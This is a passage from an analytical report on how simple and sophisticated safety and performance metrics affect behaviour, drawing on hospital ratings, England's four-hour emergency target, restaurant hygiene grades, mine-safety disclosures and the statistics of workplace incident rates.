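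The study is also weaker evidence about simple metrics than it seems, because QualityCounts was a simple display of a sophisticated measure. A newspaper reader could understand a plus or a minus in seconds but couldn't recompute it. The marks were based on figures from state records of hospital stays, which a company called Medstat had adjusted for how ill the patients were. Staff in all three groups complained that the risk-adjustment method was not transparent.

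Hibbard and colleagues think the display was crucial. They argue that most public reports are too complex to affect a hospital's reputation, which would explain why other studies found weaker effects. This is plausible but untested, because their experiment had no group of hospitals whose results were published in a detailed report or as plain death counts. The publicly rated hospitals also received more information about their peers' results than the private group did, so publicity was not the only difference. If the display did matter, an organization may be able to combine an accurate calculation with a clear result by adjusting the figures carefully and then publishing them as three symbols.

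### Measures that evaluators overlook

Managers at head office usually have detailed figures but may not use them. In an experiment summarized by Taylor (2004), Lipe and Salterio (2000) asked 58 MBA students to rate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company using balanced scorecards, sets of financial and non-financial measures tied to a company's strategy. Some measures were common to both divisions and others were unique to one. The students gave higher ratings when the common measures were good, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect. Accounting researchers call this common-measures bias.

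A company that runs both a chemical plant and a warehouse could have the same problem with its safety measures. Both sites have an injury rate, but only the chemical plant counts leaks. If head office behaves like the students, it will judge both sites by their injury rates, because that is the measure they share, and pay little attention to the leaks, even though a large leak could do far more harm.

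However, the bias depends on the results shown. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, noticed that every result in the original experiment was above target, and that good and bad results usually differed by only about four percentage points. They repeated the experiment with results either 20% above or 20% below target and got usable answers from 38 students. On a 100-point scale, good results on common measures raised the average rating by 8.7 points, and good results on unique measures raised it by 13.5. Unique measures clearly affected the ratings, but the sample was too small to show that they counted for more than common ones. Gagne and colleagues suggest that small differences in an unfamiliar measure take too much effort to interpret.

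In *The Balanced Scorecard*, Banker, Chang and Pizzini confirmed that evaluators rely more on common measures than on unique ones. But when the researchers explained how particular measures related to a division's strategy, evaluators relied more on those measures than on the common ones. In *The balanced scorecard*, Kang and Fredin (2012) also found this bias toward common measures, and proposed feedback that reminds evaluators to use every measure.

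A company could easily try these remedies. Managers at head office could read a page on why leaks matter at the chemical plant before they see the numbers, and the plant could report leaks alongside a target, so that a bad quarter is obvious. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last once managers had dozens of sites to review and bonuses to decide.

### When the measure replaces the goal

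People who use a measure can still start to treat it as if it were the goal itself. This habit, called surrogation, made the reward too high in Baker's model. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on managers' pay and found that surrogation was stronger when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, gives the example of a university that judges teaching by student evaluations, where lecturers may give higher grades near the end of term to improve their scores. In his experiment, 80 online workers made decisions as managers. Those whose pay depended on performance surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. Whether their imaginary company valued control or flexibility made no significant difference.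 But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so company culture may still matter.

People who think harder also seem to surrogate less. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, researchers scanned people's brains as they read phrases about measures and about strategy. More brain activity and slower responses went with less surrogation. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that slowing managers down would reduce surrogation.

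None of these experiments compared a simple metric with a sophisticated one, but the finding about single measures is still relevant. A manager paid only on a severity-weighted injury index is still paid on a single measure, however carefully the weights were chosen. Paying the manager on several simple measures, such as injuries, overdue machine repairs and completed inspections, is closer to the condition in which Choi and colleagues found less surrogation.

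The scorecard experiments suggest that evaluators may overlook some of the measures an organization adds. A short list that every site shares would reduce this risk, but it would leave out hazards that only one site has.

### Formulas that people have seen fail

Sophisticated metrics often rely on statistical models, and people can be quick to give up on a model that makes mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three of them, people in a university laboratory used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, online workers predicted how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information that the participants had.

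In four of the experiments, people were randomly assigned to first see the results of the model, a human forecaster, both or neither. They then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment was an earlier participant.

The model did better than the humans every time: the humans' average errors were 15–29% larger for the business students and 90–97% larger for the air passengers. But in all four experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing the model err lowered their confidence in it by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

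Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better than the human. Even those who saw this chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was weaker in the task about air passengers, where the model's error was about half that of the humans. A large enough lead may make people less reluctant to choose the model, but the two tasks also used different groups of people, so this comparison is rough.

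People were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion may be stronger among people the algorithm could replace. Physicians and safety managers are often in that position because a metric replaces part of their judgement.

The choice in these experiments was between a formula and a person, and even a plain injury rate is a formula, so the results don't favor simple metrics over sophisticated ones. If the injury rate falls in the same month that a worker loses a hand, everyone at the plant can see that the rate left out something important. Errors in a hospital's mortality ratio are harder to notice, because the ratio depends on an expected number of deaths, which nobody can observe.

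*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which includes three experiments with 841 people, notes that researchers now dispute whether people avoid algorithms by default. The earlier experiments are consistent with this doubt, since most people who had not seen the model's results chose the model. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies, with 1,199 people, on how people's judgement of errors depends on what they consider conventional. It proposes presenting an algorithm as the conventional choice to offset the harsher judgement of its mistakes. If that also works for metrics, people may tolerate errors in an old injury rate that would make them reject a new index, because they are used to the old rate.

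### A say in the measure

Giving people some control over an imperfect model can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some people had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or not use the model. Others could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, or overrule ten of the 20 predictions. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to use the model, and they made better predictions as a result.

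In a second experiment, the size of the permitted changes hardly mattered. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were. Little's decision calculus gave managers similar control by combining data with their own estimates.

A company could apply this by letting a plant manager move a severity-weighted index up or down by a few percent, with a written reason. If the experiments are a good guide, a small allowance would win nearly as much acceptance as a large one and leave less room to flatter the result. However, the participants earned more for accurate predictions, so they had no reason to push the numbers in one direction. A plant manager whose own performance is being measured has such a reason and may use the allowance to look better, as banks have done when setting their own risk weights.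 The adjustment is therefore safer for a forecast that guides the manager's decisions than for a score that determines the manager's bonus.

*Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), which repeated part of this research with online workers, only partly confirmed the benefit of letting people adjust results and ran into problems reproducing it. It also found that letting people choose the model's training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people control over both how the model works and its results worked no better than either kind of control alone.

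Participation can also reduce surrogation. Akinyele describes a 2013 experiment in which managers who helped to select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Discussing the strategy without helping to select it was not enough. A safety committee that listens to nurses or machinists but picks the metric without them may get little benefit from the meetings, though this extrapolates from choosing a strategy to choosing a safety metric.

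If staff choose a safety metric and its definition changes every year, managers can't tell whether safety is improving. They could keep a core count fixed and let staff choose the additional measures.

### Whether public exposure can replace buy-in

Wisconsin's hospitals acted on ratings they distrusted, so a metric can change what people do even when they doubt its validity. The pressure to act seems to have come from concern about reputation. Among the publicly rated hospitals, those with poor ratings tended to expect the report to hurt their public image, while those with good ratings expected it to help. The hospitals didn't expect the report to affect their market share.

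Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before a report rating hospitals was published and the year after, and found no shift in market share towards better-rated hospitals. Among people who had come across the report, only 4% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital soon after publication, and only 10% had done so within two years, though almost half had talked to others about it by then. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among those who knew of the report, 63% could soon afterwards and 46% could after two years.

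Patients might have changed hospitals more often in another state. Physicians in this part of Wisconsin mostly worked with a single hospital, so a patient who changed hospitals usually had to change doctors too. Elsewhere, a public report could threaten a hospital's income as well as its image.

Hibbard and colleagues believe that exposure works this way only if hospitals expect another widely distributed report within a year or two. Their survey asked hospitals how they expected to score in the next report, but the Alliance never published that report. The study therefore can't show how hospitals behave when several years pass and nobody publishes their scores again.

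Public exposure also doesn't determine how people try to improve their scores. When asked how their scores would rise, 62% of the publicly rated hospitals mentioned work to improve quality, but 15% expected the rise to come only from changes in how they coded their records. Better coding can make a score more accurate, but it doesn't prevent complications such as hemorrhage. People who distrust a measure but face public pressure over it have a reason to improve the number, and may see little point in improving what it is supposed to represent.

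Buy-in probably matters more here. The experiments on adjustable models and on choosing a strategy suggest that people with some control are more willing to use a tool and less likely to mistake a measure for its goal. No experiment described here tested public exposure and participation together, so it is unclear whether participation would reduce gaming under public pressure. Hibbard and colleagues suggest combining the two. They would involve hospitals in preparing the report, give them one private round of results before publication, check the data more thoroughly and make the risk adjustment more transparent.

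Exposure also works only if the audience can understand the result and cares about it. A severity-weighted index that circulates only inside a company has no such audience, so the company has to persuade plant managers to accept it or require them to use it. Otherwise, a manager who distrusts the index can ignore it.

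## Natural experiments with targets, grades and published records

Governments have imposed simple safety metrics on far more organizations than the 24 hospitals in Wisconsin's public report, with harsher penalties for bad results. Researchers can sometimes study such a policy as a natural experiment. They find people the policy affected and similar people it didn't, and use the second group to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

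These studies follow doctors, cooks and mine managers doing their ordinary jobs, often for years, so they are a better guide to practice than laboratory tasks. But nobody assigned the policies at random, so the results depend on how well the comparison group shows what would have happened without the policy. A better comparison overturned the result in one of the best-known cases, letter grades for restaurants in Los Angeles.

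### England's four-hour limit

From December 2004, England's public hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency department patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. Anyone with a list of arrival and departure times can calculate the percentage. The measure doesn't account for how ill patients are, how well doctors treat them or how long they stay beyond the four-hour limit.

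Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how doctors responded to the 95% target and what happened to their patients. Hospitals had strong reasons to meet it. Gruber and colleagues explain that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient over the limit, more than twice the $140 it earned on average for treating one. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Many departments installed software that tracked each patient against the clock, and a medical student described names on the screen that "light up like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

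### Estimating waits without the limit

The limit applied everywhere at once, and nobody had systematically collected waiting times before it, so there was no control group and no earlier period for comparison. Gruber and colleagues instead used the pattern of waiting times in 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving jumps just before four hours and drops right after. More than 10% left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute with which Hoe and Stoye are affiliated.

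Economists call such a pile-up bunching. Illness alone is unlikely to make so many people ready to leave at the same moment, and waiting times from a major American hospital have no such jump.

The researchers grouped visits by length into ten-minute intervals and set aside those lasting 180 to 400 minutes, the range in which the limit seemed to affect waits. They fitted a smooth curve to the other visits and extended it across the gap to estimate how long patients would have waited without the limit. They chose 400 minutes as the upper end because the surplus of patients before four hours then matched the shortfall after it, as it should if the limit only moved patients to earlier times.

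By this estimate, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, a reduction of 8%. Gruber and colleagues had estimated 19 minutes in a 2018 version. Patients who left within four hours because of the limit left 59 minutes sooner. The average reduction across all patients was only 7 minutes, because most would have left in under three hours anyway.

### Separating better care from a different mix of patients

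Deaths are harder to analyse because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If hospitals move some of them out sooner to meet the four-hour limit, the death rate among patients who leave before four hours rises even if nobody's care changes.

Suppose that, without the limit, 2% of patients who leave between three and four hours die within a month, compared with 4% of those who stay longer. With the limit, suppose a quarter of the patients who leave between three and four hours would otherwise have stayed longer. If care is unchanged, the death rate in this group should be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4%, or 2.5%. If the actual rate is 2.2%, the limit has reduced deaths by 12%, although a before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 2% to 2.2%.

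Those numbers are invented, but Gruber and colleagues used the same calculation for deaths, admissions and costs. Their results for affected patients were:

| Outcome | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +4.6% |
| Payments for inpatient care | +$126 per patient | +5% |
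| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within one year | −0.3 percentage points | −3% |

Doctors seem to have made many of the extra admissions mainly to end the patients' recorded wait, since procedures and days in hospital didn't rise significantly. The government still paid the hospital for each admission.

The limit's proportional reduction in deaths fell from 14% at one month to 3% at one year, mostly because more people die over the longer period. Without the limit, about 3% of these patients would have died within a month and 9% within a year. The reduction in percentage points only shrank from 0.4 to 0.3, so most of the people whom the limit helped through the first month probably survived the year. IFS estimates that the limit led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

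If the benefit lasts only one year, each year of life gained cost the government about $43,000. That is slightly above the British benchmark for worthwhile treatment, which Gruber and colleagues give as $28,000–$42,000.

### Why patients survived

The limit could have saved lives through shorter waits or extra admissions, and two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that shorter waits were the reason. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the limit shortened waits most for the most serious ones. Deaths also fell most in those groups, although admissions didn't rise more for them. On days when wards were fuller, the limit led to fewer extra admissions than on days when they were emptier, but it reduced deaths by about as much.

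The causes of death fit this explanation. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need quick treatment, accounted for about 70% of the reduction. Deaths from cancer, where an hour in the emergency department should matter little, didn't fall significantly.

When patients arrive, doctors often can't tell which of them need urgent treatment. Gruber and colleagues suggest that the limit worked because it made doctors speed up care for everyone, including people with a stroke or sepsis that nobody had recognized yet. If so, the measure was effective partly because it ignored severity.

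### Assumptions behind the mortality estimate

The estimate measures the effect of the four-hour incentive with hospitals' staff, software and routines held as they were under the limit, so it doesn't cover everything that changed after 2004. A government that introduced a similar limit elsewhere would also have to pay for the software and perhaps more staff.

The method also assumes that the limit didn't affect patients who left within three hours, but hospitals could have made them wait longer in order to rush others out. Gruber and colleagues tested this by checking whether new arrivals waited longer when many existing patients were close to the four-hour limit. Waits were longer for arrivals the researchers expected to stay more than three hours, but not for those they expected to leave sooner.

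The most important assumption is that patients whom staff moved under the limit resembled those who still stayed longer. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance. The patients whom staff moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Staff also had little opportunity to choose which patients to move, because usually only three or four were approaching the limit at once, and a typical department had about as many doctors on duty.

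However, some patients may have stayed past four hours because they were too unstable to move. If they were sicker in ways that hospital records miss, the method would predict too many deaths among the patients who moved, and would count people who were never in danger as saved by the limit. The cancer result is somewhat reassuring, since hidden differences in health would probably affect cancer deaths too. A 14% fall is still surprisingly large for an average of 21 minutes, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

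Falsified times probably don't explain the result. If staff had invented many departure times, some final digits would appear too often. Gruber and colleagues used this test to estimate that less than 1% of records were wrong. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, even though a little false recording could have let them meet it.

### Clinical objections and the proposed replacement

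Critics objected from the start that the limit was arbitrary and distorted clinical priorities. The placeholder admissions support the second objection, because doctors made decisions they would not have made for medical reasons alone. Sajid Javid, then health secretary, called the limit "the wrong target" in 2022 on similar grounds. But a distorted decision can still leave patients better off if doctors would otherwise have kept them waiting too long.

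A review for NHS England, which runs the health service, proposed a more exact alternative that would track the time to a first assessment, the time to emergency treatment for the most severely ill, the average wait of all patients and the use of same-day care. IFS saw some merit in this, because most of the lives saved were among patients the second measure would cover. It also warned that staff would have to know who was severely ill, and that hospitals might change recorded diagnoses to improve their results. Patients whose emergency went unrecognized could lose the protection of a limit that applied to everybody.

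An average has one clear advantage over the four-hour limit, which counts a five-hour wait and a 25-hour wait as one late patient each. The average includes the extra 20 hours. *Ministers ditch NHS England’s A&E target review*, in the health service trade journal HSJ, reported that ministers had effectively dropped the new measures and wanted hospitals held accountable for the four-hour standard and for waits over 12 hours.

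### Similar targets in Australia

Western Australia adopted its own four-hour rule in 2009. Geelhoed and de Klerk compared six hospitals there in *Emergency department overcrowding, mortality and the 4-hour rule in Western Australia*, published in 2012. At the three large hospitals, overcrowding eased and the death rate of emergency patients fell by about 13%. Deaths did not fall significantly at the three smaller hospitals, where overcrowding barely changed. This difference makes it more plausible that shorter waits helped reduce deaths, but the sample was small, and other improvements may have come at the same time.

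Australia then set a national target of 90%. In *The National Emergency Access Target (NEAT) and the 4-hour rule* (2016), Sullivan and colleagues compared the share of patients who left within four hours with standardized mortality ratios for emergency admissions at 59 Australian hospitals. The ratios fell as the share rose to about 83%, with no clear further benefit above that. This is a correlation, and the ratios also depend on record-keeping. Still, a hospital at 85% might gain little from pushing towards 95%, and might only add placeholder admissions.

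### The English target in 2026

England's formal standard is still 95%. Hospitals last met it over a full year in 2013–14, with 95.7%, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The share fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and rose to 74.9% in 2025–26. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions July 2026 Statistical Commentary* (2026) reports that the share was 75.4% in July 2026 and that none of the 120 hospital organizations with a major emergency department reached 95%.

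NHS England has set easier interim targets since 2023. The target for March 2026 was 78%, and hospitals reached 77.1%. The target rises to 82% in 2026–27 and to an annual average of 85% by 2028–29. The targets for 2024 to 2026 applied only to March, although performance varies with the seasons.

The national figure also combines very different services. In 2025–26 major emergency departments recorded 60.9%, compared with about 96% or more at minor-injury centres and single-specialty clinics. If more people with sprained ankles visited a minor-injury centre, the national figure would rise without anyone in a major department waiting less.

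About 10% of patients spent 12 hours or more in the emergency department in 2025–26, compared with about 3% before the pandemic. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, quotes the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine as saying that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026. Another official count measures waits only from when doctors decide to admit a patient, so it is usually lower.

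The limit gives staff a reason to hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, but no reason to hurry one who has already waited five hours. That mattered less in 2011–13, when about 5% of patients were over the limit, than it does now that a quarter are. Staff also can't move patients out when no bed is free. The National Audit Office found that 92% of beds were occupied in 2025–26, and that delays in sending recovered patients home kept many beds full. The mortality estimate comes from a time when most hospitals were close to the target, and IFS limits its favourable conclusion to such conditions, so the estimate can't show that the limit still saves as many lives.

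### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded with letter grades, which restaurants began to post in January 1998. An inspection score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to post their grades.

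In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose under the policy and that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. Higher scores alone are weak evidence of better hygiene, because inspectors know which score separates a B from an A. More importantly, they compared hospital stays for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and credited the grades with a fall of about 20%. Their study became a standard example of how a simple public signal can improve safety.

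Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reached a different conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They used hospital records from more years, added data on illnesses that the law requires doctors to report, and improved the statistical method. They also found that a very large salmonella outbreak had occurred in Southern California before the grades began.

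An outbreak can produce a false benefit in this kind of comparison. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 cases a year, and an outbreak raises the number to 125 in the year before grades are introduced. If cases then return to 100 while cases in the rest of the state stay the same, the grades will appear to have caused a 20% fall that would have happened without them.

Ho and colleagues checked this by applying the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect. The 20% figure is therefore no longer good evidence that letter grades worked in Los Angeles, since the method shows a benefit even where grading stayed the same.

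The reanalysis doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. Most people with food poisoning never go to hospital, and many catch it at home, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Customers may also value a clean kitchen for its own sake. But the case shows that people can understand, discuss and act on a grade without clear evidence that it makes them safer.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

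An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That July, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records, such as serious violations, proposed fines and deaths. The mine-safety regulator already published this information online, so the law mainly changed where people would see it.

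In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations at the SEC filers' mines fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

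Mine operators report their own injuries, so part of the 13% drop could be underreporting. However, citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. The loss of productivity also suggests that mines spent more time on safety, since hiding an injury doesn't slow production.

The comparison controls for anything that affected all mines equally, such as a general rise in concern after the explosion, but not for pressure that fell mainly on publicly traded companies. Politicians and inspectors may have paid particular attention to those companies because one of them, Massey Energy, owned Upper Big Branch.

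Christensen and colleagues also examined share prices and mutual fund holdings, and concluded that investors had become more aware of safety problems. The same records were already on the regulator's website, but apparently few investors had looked. Executives may also have read the figures more carefully once they had to report them to shareholders.

### What made the crude signals useful

In 2010, the mine records began to reach people who could put pressure on the company. The figures were the same and no simpler than before, but the new audience seems to have been enough to prompt change. An organization with a safety metric that nobody acts on may therefore gain more by changing who sees it than by changing how it is calculated.

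Staff in English hospitals could see each patient's time on a screen while they could still act on it. A nurse can't use a yearly mortality ratio to decide which patient to attend to next. The limit also applied to something that affects survival directly. In Los Angeles, customers could read the letter at the door, but inspection scores may be only loosely related to what makes diners ill. In Baker's model, the grades probably had wide uptake, but the angle between measure and goal may have been too large for that to help.

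None of these studies compares a simple metric with a sophisticated one. Gruber and colleagues compared a four-hour limit with no limit, and the two restaurant studies compared letter grades with no grades. Christensen and colleagues compared the same records in two places. A severity-adjusted waiting target might have saved more or fewer lives than the four-hour limit, and a detailed hygiene report might have had as little effect on diners' health as a letter grade.

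England came close to a direct test from May 2019 to June 2023, when 14 hospital organizations tried out standards from the review that had proposed replacing the four-hour limit, while the others kept it. During the trial, the 14 did not report how many patients stayed longer than four hours, so the official figures don't allow a comparison with the others on that measure. Researchers could still compare deaths, but the pandemic began less than a year into the trial and makes any difference hard to interpret.

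## The statistics of workplace incident rates

Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because they had records from many mines. Most managers have only their own company's records, and if a company has only a handful of injuries a year, its rate can double or halve by chance. Statistical analysis can estimate how large a change chance could produce, but not whether the injury log is complete or whether anyone acts on the rate.

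In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) asked whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is precise enough for the ways companies use it, such as judging managers, choosing contractors and testing new safety programs. Hallowell directs the Construction Safety Research Alliance, whose member companies funded the work and supplied the data. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) published a nearly identical version under the same title in a journal for safety professionals. They concluded that companies should stop using TRIR to compare contractors or track their own progress, but their case against comparing contractors is much stronger.

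### How much of a rate is luck

Hallowell and colleagues treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny, constant chance of an injury, and assume that an injury in one hour doesn't change the chance in the next. The number of injuries then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. If a company expects λ injuries in a period, the probability of exactly N injuries is

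λᴺe^(−λ) / N!

A company with a true TRIR of 1 averages one injury per 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. Over that many hours, it has a 37% chance of no injuries, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more.

If a client has 20 contractors of this size, all with a true rate of 1, then in a typical year about seven will have no incidents and one or two will have a rate of 3 or higher. If the client praises the seven and drops the worst, it is responding entirely to luck.

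Injuries aren't fully independent, since a collapsing scaffold can hurt three people at once. Hallowell and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption over hundreds of thousands of hours. But if injuries cluster, the count varies more than the Poisson formula predicts, so the margins of error below are probably a little too narrow.

A company knows its injury count but not its true rate, so it has to work backwards. Hallowell and colleagues use a formula called the Wilson interval. For events as rare as injuries, the 95% interval for the expected number of injuries simplifies to

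N + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(N + 0.96).

Multiplying both ends of the 95% confidence interval for a company's injury count by 200,000 and dividing by the hours worked gives an interval for its total recordable incident rate (TRIR). A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1, with an interval of 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its TRIR doubles, but the new interval is 0.55 to 7.29, and luck could easily explain the difference.

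This interval is a range of true rates that fit the data, not a range of results to expect. Hallowell and colleagues misread it when they write that a rate below 0.18 would be unusually low for the company. By their own calculation, a company with a true rate of 1 has a 37% chance of recording zero.

### Comparing companies

Hallowell and colleagues illustrate the problem with three invented companies:

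| Company | Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,128 |
| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company A had an injury in its first 1,000 hours, so its rate means very little. Company C looks nearly twice as safe as company B, but their intervals overlap, and Hallowell and colleagues conclude that the two records are statistically indistinguishable.

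They are right about B and C, but overlapping intervals don't prove it. A direct test compares each company's share of the injuries with its share of the hours. B worked 14% of the combined hours and had seven of the 31 injuries, or 23%. If the two companies were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Suppose instead that two companies each work 2.5 million hours, and one has 12 injuries while the other has 26. Their intervals, 0.55 to 1.68 and 1.42 to 3.05, also overlap, but luck would produce a gap this large only about three times in 100. A manager who checks only whether the intervals overlap will therefore miss some real differences.

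Companies often report TRIR to one or two decimal places. To justify writing 1.0, a company needs a 95% confidence interval of about 0.95 to 1.05, a margin of 5% on either side. The margin is roughly 1.96/√N as a share of the rate, where N is the number of injuries, so the company needs about 1,540 injuries. At a rate of 1, that takes about 300 million hours of work, and a second decimal place would take about 30 billion. Very few companies are as large as Fluor, then the second-largest US construction firm, which logged 394 million hours in 2013 including its subcontractors' work, according to the trade publication ISHN.

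This is a good reason to stop printing decimals, but few safety decisions depend on the difference between 1.0 and 1.1. A company with a rate of 1.0 over 10 million hours has an interval of 0.76 to 1.32, which rules out a rate of 2.

### What "96% to 98% random" means

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies. For each company, they looked for the best-fitting statistical model and repeatedly tested its predictions on data they had set aside. The best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2–4% of trials, so they describe the rate as 96–98% random. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data, which is more than eight years.

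Safety professionals still repeat the claim that TRIR does not predict future TRIR. Johnson (2025), in *NSC News*, lists it among the takeaways from a forum at that year's National Safety Congress.

The 96% figure doesn't show that a company with a long-run rate of 1 is no safer than one with a long-run rate of 4. If a company were equally safe every month for 15 years, all the changes in its monthly rate would be random, but its 15-year average would still be a good guide to how often its workers got hurt. Hallowell and colleagues also describe the figure both as the share of trials that missed the observed rate and as the share of variation caused by luck, which are different quantities.

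The reported amount of data can't be right either. The 2020 version and the journal version both give 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, although the 2020 version's opening list of key takeaways gives 17 years. Over 15 years, Hallowell's ten companies would have averaged 217 billion hours a year, equivalent to about 109 million full-time workers at 2,000 hours each. Death counts and rates from the Midwest Economic Policy Institute (2019) imply that all of US construction had only about 5 million workers. The 61 organizations that sent safety data to the Construction Industry Institute for 2024 logged a total of 1.9 billion hours.

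The true total may be 3.26 billion hours rather than 3.26 trillion. Each company would then have worked about 1.8 million hours a month and, at a TRIR of 1, had about nine injuries. That count would typically vary by about three by chance, which fits the finding that monthly rates are hard to predict. With 3.26 trillion hours, each company would have had about 9,000 injuries a month at the same TRIR, and its rate would typically have varied by only about 1%.

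The error makes it harder to judge what the study found about deaths, but it doesn't affect the confidence intervals, which come from the formula and not from the companies' records.

### Whether minor injuries give warning of deaths

Many managers track minor injuries because they believe these predict deaths. This belief comes from the safety pyramid of H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents. He assumed that minor and severe injuries have the same causes and occur in fixed ratios. If that is right, halving minor injuries should also halve deaths. Rebbitt, a safety professional, doubts Heinrich's original ratios but thinks using ratios may still have merit.

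Hallowell and colleagues found no association between changes in TRIR and deaths, and concluded that the two have different causes. The construction magazine ENR also noted that the industry's national recordable injury rates had fallen over a decade without a corresponding fall in death rates. A plausible explanation is that a worker can cut a finger with almost any tool, but deaths usually involve a lot of energy, as in a fall from a roof or a collision with a truck. A campaign for better gloves would therefore lower TRIR without preventing falls from roofs.

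However, the companies may have had too few deaths to reveal an association, and neither version of the study gives the number. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, published in 2026, collected records from 31 utility and construction companies. They had 361 million hours over 22 months and only four deaths. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours would include about 36 deaths. (At the same rate, 3.26 trillion hours would include about 36,000, nearly three times the number in all of US construction over 15 years.)

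If deaths were twice as common when a company's underlying injury rate was high, and half of all hours fell in such periods, the 36 deaths would split into about 24 and 12. A standard test would detect that difference only about half the time, even if the researchers knew which periods had the high rate. If deaths were only 50% more common, the test would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

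At the average death rate for US construction, the ten companies would have had about 270 deaths, enough that a doubling of the death rate in dangerous months would be hard to miss if researchers knew which months those were. But researchers have to identify them from monthly injury rates, which vary mostly by chance, so even a strong association would look weak. The study is therefore poor evidence that no association exists.

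Cooper, in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, partly defends incident rates on this point, though without naming Hallowell's study. Cooper considers the rates unreliable and opposes using them for bonuses, but thinks it is still unclear whether they predict deaths. Cooper cites a 2003 Australian study in which mining deaths persisted while injuries causing time off work declined, but also cites research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health on a very large set of mining records, including one study of more than 25,000 establishments. Cooper considers this research strong evidence that such rates can predict future deaths.

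Both sets of findings could be right. A pattern can appear in data from thousands of workplaces but not in the records of ten companies, and the dangers in mining differ from those in construction. Even if the pattern is real, a plant with one death every 20 years can't use its own record to check whether minor injuries give warning of fatal ones. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

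### A comparison with a severity-weighted rate

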